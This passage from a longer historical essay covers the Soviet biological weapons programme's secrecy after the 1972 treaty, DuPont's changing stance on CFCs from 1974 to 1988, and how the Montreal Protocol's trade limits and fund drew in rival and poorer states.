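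Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to propose a weapons programme based on modern biotechnology. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum, but friends told him it was modelled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. The 1938 date is almost certainly wrong, because fission was not discovered until that December. The friends may have been thinking of Flerov's 1942 letter.

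Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme. It had stagnated, and some officers wanted to close it because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Smirnov could now argue that the Americans were bound to exploit the new genetics and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. American restraint could not ease Soviet fears of China, which some of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought was the main target. The two countries had fought along their border in 1969.

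### What the Soviet delegates at Asilomar knew

The National Library of Medicine identifies the head of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar as Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov at the Academy of Sciences. In 1972 Baev had helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for molecular biology and the genetics of microorganisms. He later recalled that a paper by Jonathan Beckwith in *Nature* in November 1969 had first drawn his attention to the field's possibilities. Beckwith and his colleagues had isolated a bacterial gene and publicly warned about what governments might do with such methods, but Baev recalled the science rather than the warning.

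Cobb writes that the affable Soviet delegates were involved in the secret weapons programme. It is harder to establish what each of them knew. Leitenberg says that a small group of senior Academy scientists helped to keep the programme going, and Baev moved in their circle. But the documents from the time remain secret, and Zilinskas explains that even managers in Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work, were not told about top-level decisions. A delegate could have worked on part of the programme without knowing its full purpose.

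Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding military uses from the discussion, and the Western organisers did not ask the Soviet delegates about them. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) quotes him as later saying that he and his colleagues had believed "somewhat naively" in a treaty that everyone observed. Asking would probably have achieved little, since the Soviet delegates could not have answered truthfully. But the organisers might have noticed that the treaty they were relying on had no inspectors.

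### Whether Moscow believed the American renunciation

Zilinskas calls Soviet distrust of Nixon's announcement an important factor in the decision to build the new programme. Soviet officials did express distrust. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons facilities and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. But Petrovsky's visit, and presumably most of the KGB's briefings, came after the decision, so they are weak evidence of what persuaded Soviet leaders in 1971. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended.

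The United States had given the Soviets reason for doubt. Since 1965 the FBI and the army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing the programme that Nixon had just ended. Other American agencies learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

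Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents he cites never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about 1971. His conclusion is still plausible, because the programme's supporters had strong reasons of their own. The Soviet Union needed to keep up if the Americans were lying, and if they were telling the truth, it could have a weapon that its main rival lacked and did not expect. A renunciation cannot restrain a rival that sees an advantage in cheating whether or not it believes the renunciation.

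### Discovery and punishment

A party that cares only about its own gain will break an agreement if the gain exceeds the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. Suppose the gain is 20 and the penalty is 50. The party will then cheat only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. If the penalty is 10, it will cheat even if discovery is certain.

In 1974 an academic could not benefit from breaking the moratorium without revealing the breach. The San Francisco team stood to gain more, and after their mistake they could learn from the forbidden bacteria before anyone outside found out. The Soviet programme benefited from secrecy itself, because its weapons were most valuable if nobody knew about them.

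The Soviet weapons program also had good cover, because a real civilian biotechnology industry made its nominally civilian sites look ordinary. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on weapons under the name of the Academy of Sciences, civilian ministries or Biopreparat, in addition to five military facilities. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk led American intelligence to suspect an accident at a military facility. According to the Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and the accident was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

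The programme did not end quickly even after Pasechnik's defection to Britain in October 1989 provided proof of it. Leitenberg writes that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme, without success. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. As of 1990, the Soviet stockpiles still contained only genetically unmodified strains, so genetic engineering had not yet produced the arsenal that Ovchinnikov had promised.

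Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed, and Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

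## The ozone warning and competing CFC producers, 1974–1988

The companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked much more openly than the Soviet weapons laboratories. They sold the chemicals for spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

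Neither chemist competed with the producers, so no company had reason to suspect them of trying to take its customers. The first clear warning from one producer to the others came twelve years later, from DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont had more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's.

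### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs became popular because they do not burn, are not very toxic and react with almost nothing. That stability also means nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there.

Molina and Rowland asked where the molecules would end up. Over several years, moving air carries them intact into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground and holds most of the ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so it shields the CFCs too while they are below it. Once they have risen above most of it, the light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom, which then reacts in two steps:

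Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide. In the second, a lone oxygen atom reacts with the chlorine monoxide, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen without using up the chlorine, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

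*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the two chemists held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The chemists said that losing even 10% of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFC sprays.

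A producer's own chemists could check the individual reactions in a laboratory. Estimating the total ozone loss was much harder, because it depended on many other reactions in the stratosphere and on future CFC sales. At the end of the 1970s, a National Academy of Sciences report predicted a loss of 16%, but by 1982 and 1983 the academy's estimates had fallen to between 2% and 4%. Waiting until a loss could be measured was also dangerous, because CFCs rise slowly, and those already in the air would keep reaching the stratosphere and destroying ozone long after the factories had closed.

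### DuPont's promise and the aerosol ban

In 1972, before Molina and Rowland began studying CFCs, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what became of the chemicals, noting that the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research panel, which Andersen and colleagues say eventually funded at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories. After 1974 the companies used joint research to test the ozone theory.

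While that research went on, DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years. It also promised to stop making CFCs if scientists showed that they were harmful. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates the promise to 1974. *Du Pont*, a paper by critics of the company, quotes a June 1975 newspaper advertisement that repeated it. DuPont said it would need "reputable evidence" but didn't say what evidence would qualify or who would decide, so the promise was a very weak form of what Fearon calls tying its hands.

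The producers also fought the theory in public. A DuPont spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. *Aerosol Age*, a trade magazine, suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

Many customers gave up CFC sprays anyway. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household sprays, announced that it was abandoning CFCs and advertised its new propellants as safe for the ozone layer. Other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The alternatives were also much cheaper. By the time the American government banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American manufacturer had switched.

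Canada, Sweden and a few other countries also restricted CFC sprays, but most European governments did not. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for use in sprays. Andersen and colleagues note that European spray makers denied having any alternative, although the sprays they exported to the United States contained no CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the ban lost American producers an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont managers had good reason to conclude that a restriction only in the United States would hurt them and leave ICI free to sell.

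In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and customers. According to *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993), including the customers was so effective because small refrigeration businesses operated in every congressional district, and their owners could tell a senator exactly whose jobs were in danger. Ronald Reagan's election that November brought in an administration with little interest in new rules.

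DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes by then, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. DuPont all but stopped work on them soon after the election, once it no longer expected a law that would make customers pay more. It had already invested substantially in substitutes, spending some $70 million in the second half of the 1970s according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, or $15 million in the late 1970s according to Linden.

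### The argument over growth

In the early 1980s, DuPont's spokesmen told scientists that the CFC market was mature. This reassured Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, because the academy's lower estimates of ozone loss were based on flat production. In 1984 Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, told an audience at Columbia University that production was growing. A DuPont manager called his figures scandalously wrong.

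Cicerone was right, as Linden reports that CFC output rose by roughly 7% a year after the 1982 recession. The company had a partial excuse, since total production in 1986 had only just returned to its mid-1970s level. But the total was flat because a fall in sprays had offset rapid growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. Once the spray market had shrunk, nothing offset that growth.

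The danger depended heavily on how fast emissions grew. By 1986 DuPont accepted that all the computer models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times their level at the time. At 7% growth a year, emissions would triple in about 16 years and quintuple in about 24. At 3%, tripling would take about 37 years, and with no growth it would never happen. Someone who believed DuPont's sales forecast could therefore accept all of the chemistry and still see no urgency.

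In March 1986, the EPA confronted the producers with three independent studies that all predicted growth in CFC demand. DuPont officials insisted they had not known about the expected growth before then. Watson later accused the industry of lying. DuPont was the world's largest producer and very likely knew at least as much about demand for its own product as Cicerone did.

### DuPont supports a limit, 1986

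In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted such a sudden loss, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused it. But the "ozone hole" frightened the public in a way that a forecast for the next century had not.

Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the company's position in June 1986. They combined the new growth figures with models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report and found significant ozone loss in almost every case they tried. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

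In a statement dated 26 September, DuPont changed its position and called for an international agreement to limit emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current emissions and said that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over the previous twenty years. It had previously cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. Now it argued that scientists might need decades to resolve the uncertainty, and that it would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions in the meantime. It said that companies could introduce substitutes in about five years with the right incentives.

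The statement does not mention the Antarctic ozone hole. A DuPont spokesman did connect the two, according to Montague in a campaign newsletter, but the company's written argument depended on growth and uncertainty. The discovery of the hole may still have mattered by making stricter American laws more likely. Steed and the director of the Alliance both expected such laws unless the industry acted first.

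DuPont was now warning its competitors that CFCs needed controls, and Steed tried to persuade them through the chemical manufacturers' association. They could repeat much of his calculation, since the models were public and the association collected production figures from its members. But the European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and that it wanted a treaty that would give it the market. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, provided it allowed some growth.

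Atochem and ICI responded much like the invented rival whose belief rises from 10% to 14% after a warning from a company that gives up little by issuing it. DuPont had given up very little by September 1986, because it was asking for a limit on everyone and had promised no cuts of its own. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as sceptical and obstructive even after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by about half.

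### Three weeks in March 1988

On 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the treaty, an aircraft was measuring the air inside the ozone hole. The trade magazine C&EN (1988) reported that chlorine monoxide, which forms partway through the cycle, rose to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply. This was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica, but the air there was unusually cold and isolated, so chlorine might not have been doing the same elsewhere.

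In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter of 4 March. According to *Du Pont*, he stood by the 1975 promise but denied that the scientific evidence yet called for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". He also wrote that no one had a measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel published its findings. NASA and other agencies had set up the panel in October 1986, and more than 100 scientists took part. They re-examined nearly all the ground and satellite measurements of ozone instead of summarising published work. The Ozone Trends Panel's *Introduction* reports that average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north fell by 1.7% to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986, after allowing for natural cycles, including changes in the sun. Those latitudes include most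 of the United States and Europe.

The winter losses were larger, at 2.3% to 6.2%, and exceeded the 0.8% to 2.0% that most models had predicted for roughly the same region. The panel was more cautious about the cause. It said that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the northern loss, and its firmest conclusion about man-made chlorine was about Antarctica.

The panel also rejected some alarming results. Earlier reports based on satellite data had suggested that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone a year, but the panel found that this figure was much too high because it relied on unjustified assumptions about how part of the satellite instruments had deteriorated. A sceptical company could see that the panel had not accepted every number that made CFCs look bad.

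The panel's members included Rowland and, as the only one from industry, McFarland. When the report came out, DuPont could ask McFarland, its own scientist, whether the analysis was sound. McFarland and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production. On 24 March, nine days after the report and less than three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out its production entirely.

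McFarland's membership also bears on whether Heckert's letter was misleading. It was if McFarland had told Heckert what the panel was finding. But McFarland may have kept the results confidential until publication, in which case Heckert may not have known that his argument was about to fail. Maxwell and Briscoe say only that the two scientists made their recommendation as soon as the report was public.

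In its announcement, DuPont said it would stop as substitutes became available, but the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted in April that the company had given no timetable. The foam packaging makers in the same article pledged to stop using the most destructive CFCs by the end of the year. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, later committed the company to finishing by the turn of the century, according to the summary of his article *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

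### Sharing toxicity tests and competing for the market

ICI was unimpressed by the announcement. One of its managers, Mike Harris, said it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a DuPont vice-president had argued for moving quickly because he thought other producers would announce a withdrawal if DuPont did not. DuPont wanted to be first and get most of the credit.

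By then the producers were already working together to assess possible substitutes. In late 1987 and early 1988, 13 of them from around the world founded two joint programmes, one to test whether the substitutes were toxic and the other to study what they would do in the environment. By the mid-1990s the programmes had 17 members.

Toxicity testing suited cooperation because it was slow and every company needed the same results. If thirteen companies each tested the same compound, they would pay thirteen times for the same information. By pooling their money, they could also hire respected outside scientists, whose findings regulators were more likely to trust than a manufacturer's own.

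A bad test result could be expensive. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, Steed said that DuPont had recently put a promising replacement for a CFC solvent into a two-year animal test. Before the test was over, the biologists warned the company not to count on the compound. HFC-134a, DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioning, still had to pass tests that the company expected to take at least five years.

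The programmes that included almost all the companies dealt only with safety, and the companies mostly did not share what they knew about manufacturing. Falkner describes a fierce race to make HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would begin by the end of 1990, several months before ICI's first factory was due to open. Some smaller agreements went beyond safety, such as a joint research programme between Atochem and Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer.

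Under this arrangement, the companies could tell each other whether a chemical was poisonous without revealing how to make it cheaply, and a treaty gave all of them a reason to want to find out. Being able to share the safety finding separately avoided the problem that had stopped the United States from explaining complex weapon locks to China.

### Whether evidence or profit persuaded DuPont

One explanation for DuPont's decisions is that scientists persuaded it. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced DuPont and the American government, and through them other firms and governments. The strongest case for this explanation is that DuPont acted once it had the evidence it had said was missing. In 1979 the company said that nobody had detected ozone depletion, and in 1986 that measurements showed no lasting global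 change. In March 1988 Heckert refused to stop making CFCs because he saw no measurement of the damage. The panel then measured a decline over the Northern Hemisphere, which DuPont's own scientist had helped to check, and the company changed its mind in nine days.

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered more than this account allows. American demand for CFCs had fallen after the aerosol ban, leaving producers with too many factories. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and the two main kinds had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The substitutes would need sophisticated chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so few small competitors could make them. DuPont had a head start in research and could expect higher margins. But customers would not pay more for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments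 to take CFCs off the market.

The price estimates show why this could be attractive. Experts assembled by the EPA in 1987 thought the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Maxwell and Briscoe say producers expected to sell them for five to ten times as much as CFCs. If both estimates are applied to a CFC price of $1.50, a kilogram of substitute might cost $4.50 to $7.50 to make and sell for $7.50 to $15. The margin could then be anywhere from zero to $10.50, or up to seven times the assumed CFC price.

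DuPont also had to guess how many customers would buy the new chemicals. By 1990 it hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the old price, replacing 40% of CFC sales would double revenue, but replacing only 15% would cut it by a quarter. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that had once needed ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to fluorinated substitutes like DuPont's. The rest had found other methods or done without. The share of uses may differ from the share of sales, but this figure suggests that a forecast of large profits would have been optimistic.

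Some of this risk was visible before March 1988. In January the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean electronic parts with a water-based method that worked as well as the usual CFC solvent. Electronics companies later moved to such methods, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

The European suspicion of a secret breakthrough is easier to test. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely CFC substitutes and found few before 1987. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until governments signed the treaty, they should have rushed to patent them right afterwards, but the count rose gradually, without a spike. Patents don't cover everything a company knows, but Dugoua argues that trade secrets were hard to keep in this industry and that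 a company that delayed risked losing the patent to a competitor.

Those results are evidence against a hidden breakthrough. They are much weaker evidence against Maxwell and Briscoe's argument, which requires only that DuPont expected to do better than its rivals in a race that had barely started. The dates contradict another popular theory, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were expiring. General Motors patented the CFC family around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the basic patents must have run out decades earlier. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them.

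DuPont's behaviour in 1980 is the hardest fact to reconcile with the profit explanation. The EPA was proposing the kind of rule that would have created a market for substitutes. DuPont already had candidate substitutes and a poorly performing CFC business, but it organised a lobby against the rule and shelved the research. If DuPont had expected to profit from expensive substitutes, it should have supported the rule.

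DuPont's decision to back a worldwide limit in 1986 fits a commercial calculation at least as well as it fits new evidence, especially as the company still denied that anyone had measured a global loss of ozone. The 1980 rule would have applied only in the United States, where producers had already lost sales to Europe after the aerosol ban. By 1986 governments were negotiating a treaty that would also bind ICI and Atochem. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not favour European producers.

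The profit motive explains the decision of March 1988 less well. DuPont's expected profits from substitutes were about the same on 24 March as on 4 March, when Heckert had refused to stop producing CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the choice was already clear because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. But if DuPont had already decided to leave the business, it had little reason to refuse three senators in writing and then publicly reverse itself within three weeks.

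No law required DuPont to go as far as a complete phase-out. The treaty called for a cut of about half, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the EPA first called for a complete phase-out in September, six months after DuPont did. Limits without a phase-out might also have let producers charge more, and a company interested only in that gain would have wanted the limits to last. The campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News claimed that CFC prices rose by 30% within a month of the first limits in July 1989, although production costs had not changed.

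But DuPont officials knew that the panel's findings would make governments move faster. The report changed both the scientific evidence and what the company could expect from regulators at once, so it is impossible to separate the two effects by their dates.

The executives' later statements do not settle the question. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision, which is hard to believe of a company leaving a market worth $2.7 billion a year. Glas told The New York Times that his children were delighted and that "it felt good" (Abbotts, 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). But he also spoke of the "tremendous market potential" that regulation would create, and he could easily have meant both.

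The two explanations work better together than either does alone. The invented rival had to be more than 30% sure of the danger before it would give up 30 to pause. If it could recover 20 of that by selling a substitute, it would need to be only 10% sure. The prospect of selling substitutes meant DuPont needed less evidence, and the panel then gave it much more than it had before.

Unlike the invented rival, DuPont would have suffered little of the physical harm, since most of the skin cancers and crop damage would have affected other people. It had more to lose from the reactions of customers and legislators, and from damage to its reputation. The panel's report was therefore a commercial problem for DuPont even if its managers doubted the science, because the people who could restrict its sales believed the report.

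## How rival and poorer states came to give up CFCs, 1985–2021

DuPont could close its own CFC plants, but its competitors could keep producing unless their governments stopped them. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit CFCs. The two largest producers, the United States and the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union), had each proposed a rule it already followed. The Americans wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, as they had in 1978. The Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity like the one they had adopted in 1980, which left their factories plenty of room to increase output.

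### What each government had at stake

The United States had a reason to cut CFCs even if nobody else did. The EPA estimated that halving them would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion over several generations, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the country acted alone, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. Both benefit estimates depend on very long forecasts and on the value put on a life, but even a tenth of either would exceed the cost. Some of President Reagan's cabinet opposed a treaty anyway. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), declassified papers show that the Council of Economic Advisers helped sway the cabinet and that Reagan wrote guidance for the negotiators by hand.

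European governments disagreed. West Germany was moving towards eliminating CFCs by 2000, while Britain and France defended their CFC producers, ICI and Atochem. Britain shows that a government's own scientists may have little influence on its policy. Its government went on resisting large cuts even though the British Antarctic Survey had discovered the ozone hole and Joseph Farman, who led the work, publicly blamed CFCs.

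The Soviet Union planned its economy in five-year cycles and was already building new CFC plants. It is hard to tell how much its leaders relied on Soviet atmospheric scientists. China and India used very little CFC per person and wanted many more refrigerators. They objected that richer countries had released most of the CFCs and now expected poorer ones to pay for substitutes, so they had little reason to dispute the chemistry.

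American scientists had done much of the modelling, so other governments might have suspected that the results suited American companies. In April 1987 scientists met at Würzburg in West Germany and ran different models on the same sets of assumed emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) told the negotiators the scientists' conclusion, which was that controls on CFCs could protect the ozone layer. After that, governments could still object to the cost of a treaty, but it was harder for them to claim that the problem existed only in another country's model.

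### The terms agreed in Montreal

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. The text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires. The richer members accepted this timetable:

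| Starting in | Limit on each member's consumption |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs no higher than in 1986 |
| January 1992 | Halons no higher than in 1986 |
| July 1993 | CFCs at 80% of the 1986 level |
| July 1998 | CFCs at 50% of the 1986 level |

Production had to follow the same schedule, except that a country could make an extra 10% of its 1986 output, rising to 15% in the last stage, mainly to supply poorer members. An American campaigner told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*) that the final cut was therefore only 35%.

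The limits applied to the total damage the chemicals could do. Members multiplied the tonnage of each chemical by an estimate of its power to destroy ozone, so giving up a tonne of CFC-11 counted as much as giving up 1.25 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113. This let each country start with whichever CFC was cheapest to replace.

The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to make cuts until most of the large consumers had joined.

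The negotiators also expected the first cuts to be wrong. Members had to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. If they could not reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The decision would bind even the countries that voted against it. Andersen and colleagues recall that UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, let industry experts onto the panels but did not let governments censor the findings.

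Two exceptions made the treaty acceptable to countries that might otherwise have refused it. The first allowed a country to finish plants that it had started or ordered before 16 September 1987, if national legislation had already provided for them at the beginning of that year. This suited the Soviet Union. Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air* reports that the chief Soviet delegate predicted his government would eventually approve the pact. The plants had to be complete by the end of 1990 and could not raise consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. Their output was added to the country's 1986 production, the baseline for the cuts, so the country could make more even after the cuts took effect. A country that had made 100 units in 1986 and then added a plant making 20 could still make 60 after the final cut, instead of 50.

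The other exception gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, provided that they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. China and India had about 1.9 billion people, so they could have gone up to about 570,000 tonnes a year. The United States and the European Community were making about 750,000 tonnes, and halving that would save only 375,000. In principle, China and India could have more than offset that saving without breaking the treaty. Neither had joined it, as India did not attend the conference and China did not sign.

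### How trade limits made joining worthwhile

A country that stayed out of the Protocol could free-ride, using cheap CFCs while benefiting from other countries' protection of the ozone layer. It might also gain customers as factories elsewhere closed. The Protocol therefore limited trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year of the treaty coming into force, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1993, members also had to count CFCs they exported to non-members as their own consumption.

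The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that these limits made each country prefer to join if enough others had, as in an assurance game. Without them, each country would have done best to stay out whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

For example, suppose a country has 100 equal trading partners and loses 1 unit of value for each one it can no longer trade with. It loses 20 units by being a member, after subtracting the small benefit it gets from its own cuts. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it is a member, so the example leaves that benefit out.

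| Partners that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 |

The tipping point is 60. If fewer have joined, the country stays out, partly because joining would cut it off from the majority. If more have joined, it joins too, which makes staying out a little worse for each country still outside. If a fund paid 15 of the 20 that membership costs, the tipping point would fall to between 52 and 53. But if membership cost 120, the country would stay out even when all the others had joined, so trade limits cannot bring countries into a treaty that costs them too much.

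A few large economies mattered far more than the rest. Andersen and colleagues note that almost all the countries with significant production or use had signed, and that many CFC users in developing countries were factories that belonged to multinational companies or made goods for export to rich countries. In *Cable State 319737*, the U.S. Department of State also instructed its diplomats to urge their host governments to join before the end of 1988.

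Threats to stop trade often fail because they hurt the country that carries them out. Barrett thinks this threat was believable because members worried about leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. A government that had closed its own CFC plants had little reason to let foreign plants take their customers. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he adds that members never had to impose the restrictions.

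That fits his theory but also makes it difficult to test, because the outcome would look the same if the threat had never been needed. The best evidence comes from the order in which countries ratified. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) treats ratification as a game in which governments decide in each period whether to join, and uses the dates to estimate whether one country's decision affected the others. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites Wagner's work as showing that early members drew others in because of the trade limits. Ratification dates can also cluster for other reasons, such as an approaching meeting, so this evidence supports Barrett's theory but doesn't prove that trade was the main cause.

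Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups of players could link trade to a shared benefit. Groups tried the link less often when it took effect only after enough players had voted for it than when any single player could impose it, but they coordinated more reliably and did better overall. This result lends some support to Montreal's rule that the treaty would take effect only after countries with two-thirds of consumption had ratified it.

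### The fund that brought in China and India

By the time members met in London in June 1990, the Soviet Union had joined, but China and India attended only as observers. Both wanted money and access to the new technology before joining. The members agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000 and set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and would grow by up to $80 million if more countries, above all China and India, joined.

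China announced a year later that it would join, and the members raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes much of the treaty's success to these negotiations over money and technology.

The timing suggests that the fund was necessary, but not that it was enough, because the market for non-members was shrinking over the same two years. More than 70 countries were members by June 1991, so a Chinese factory that hoped to export refrigerators had good reason to want its government to join. Barrett also sees a link between the fund and the trade restrictions. Punishing a poor country for refusing to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused would have seemed unfair, and the fund removed that objection.

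Rich countries could now promise money to the fund and then not pay. By the end of 1992 France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had fallen behind on their contributions, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. India had reason to complain, because its phase-out had a net cost of about $1.6 billion and the fund had approved some $24 million of that over four years, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*. Payments later grew, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion in total.

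### Shared expertise or national interest

The political scientist Peter Haas gives much of the credit for the agreement to an epistemic community, a network of specialists in several countries who agree on what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists some of its members, including Rowland, Molina, Cicerone and Watson in the United States, Farman in Britain, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen in West Germany, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Haas argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that members of this community persuaded individual officials and in some cases took over the channels through which governments made decisions.

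In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) look instead at how much each country stood to suffer from ozone loss and how much it would pay to prevent it. A vulnerable country with low costs should push for a treaty, and a less vulnerable one with high costs should resist. This explains the positions of most of the countries they studied, but West Germany and the United States, two of the most important, do not fit well. West Germany should have resisted and the United States should have taken a middle position, yet both supported large cuts by the end.

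Haas can explain the American case more easily, since scientists and officials in the network he describes had direct access to the US government. But the EPA's estimates suggest that the United States had a much stronger interest in a treaty than Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's classification implies. The experts helped to reveal that interest, because nobody could have calculated the benefit of preventing ozone loss without their forecasts of it.

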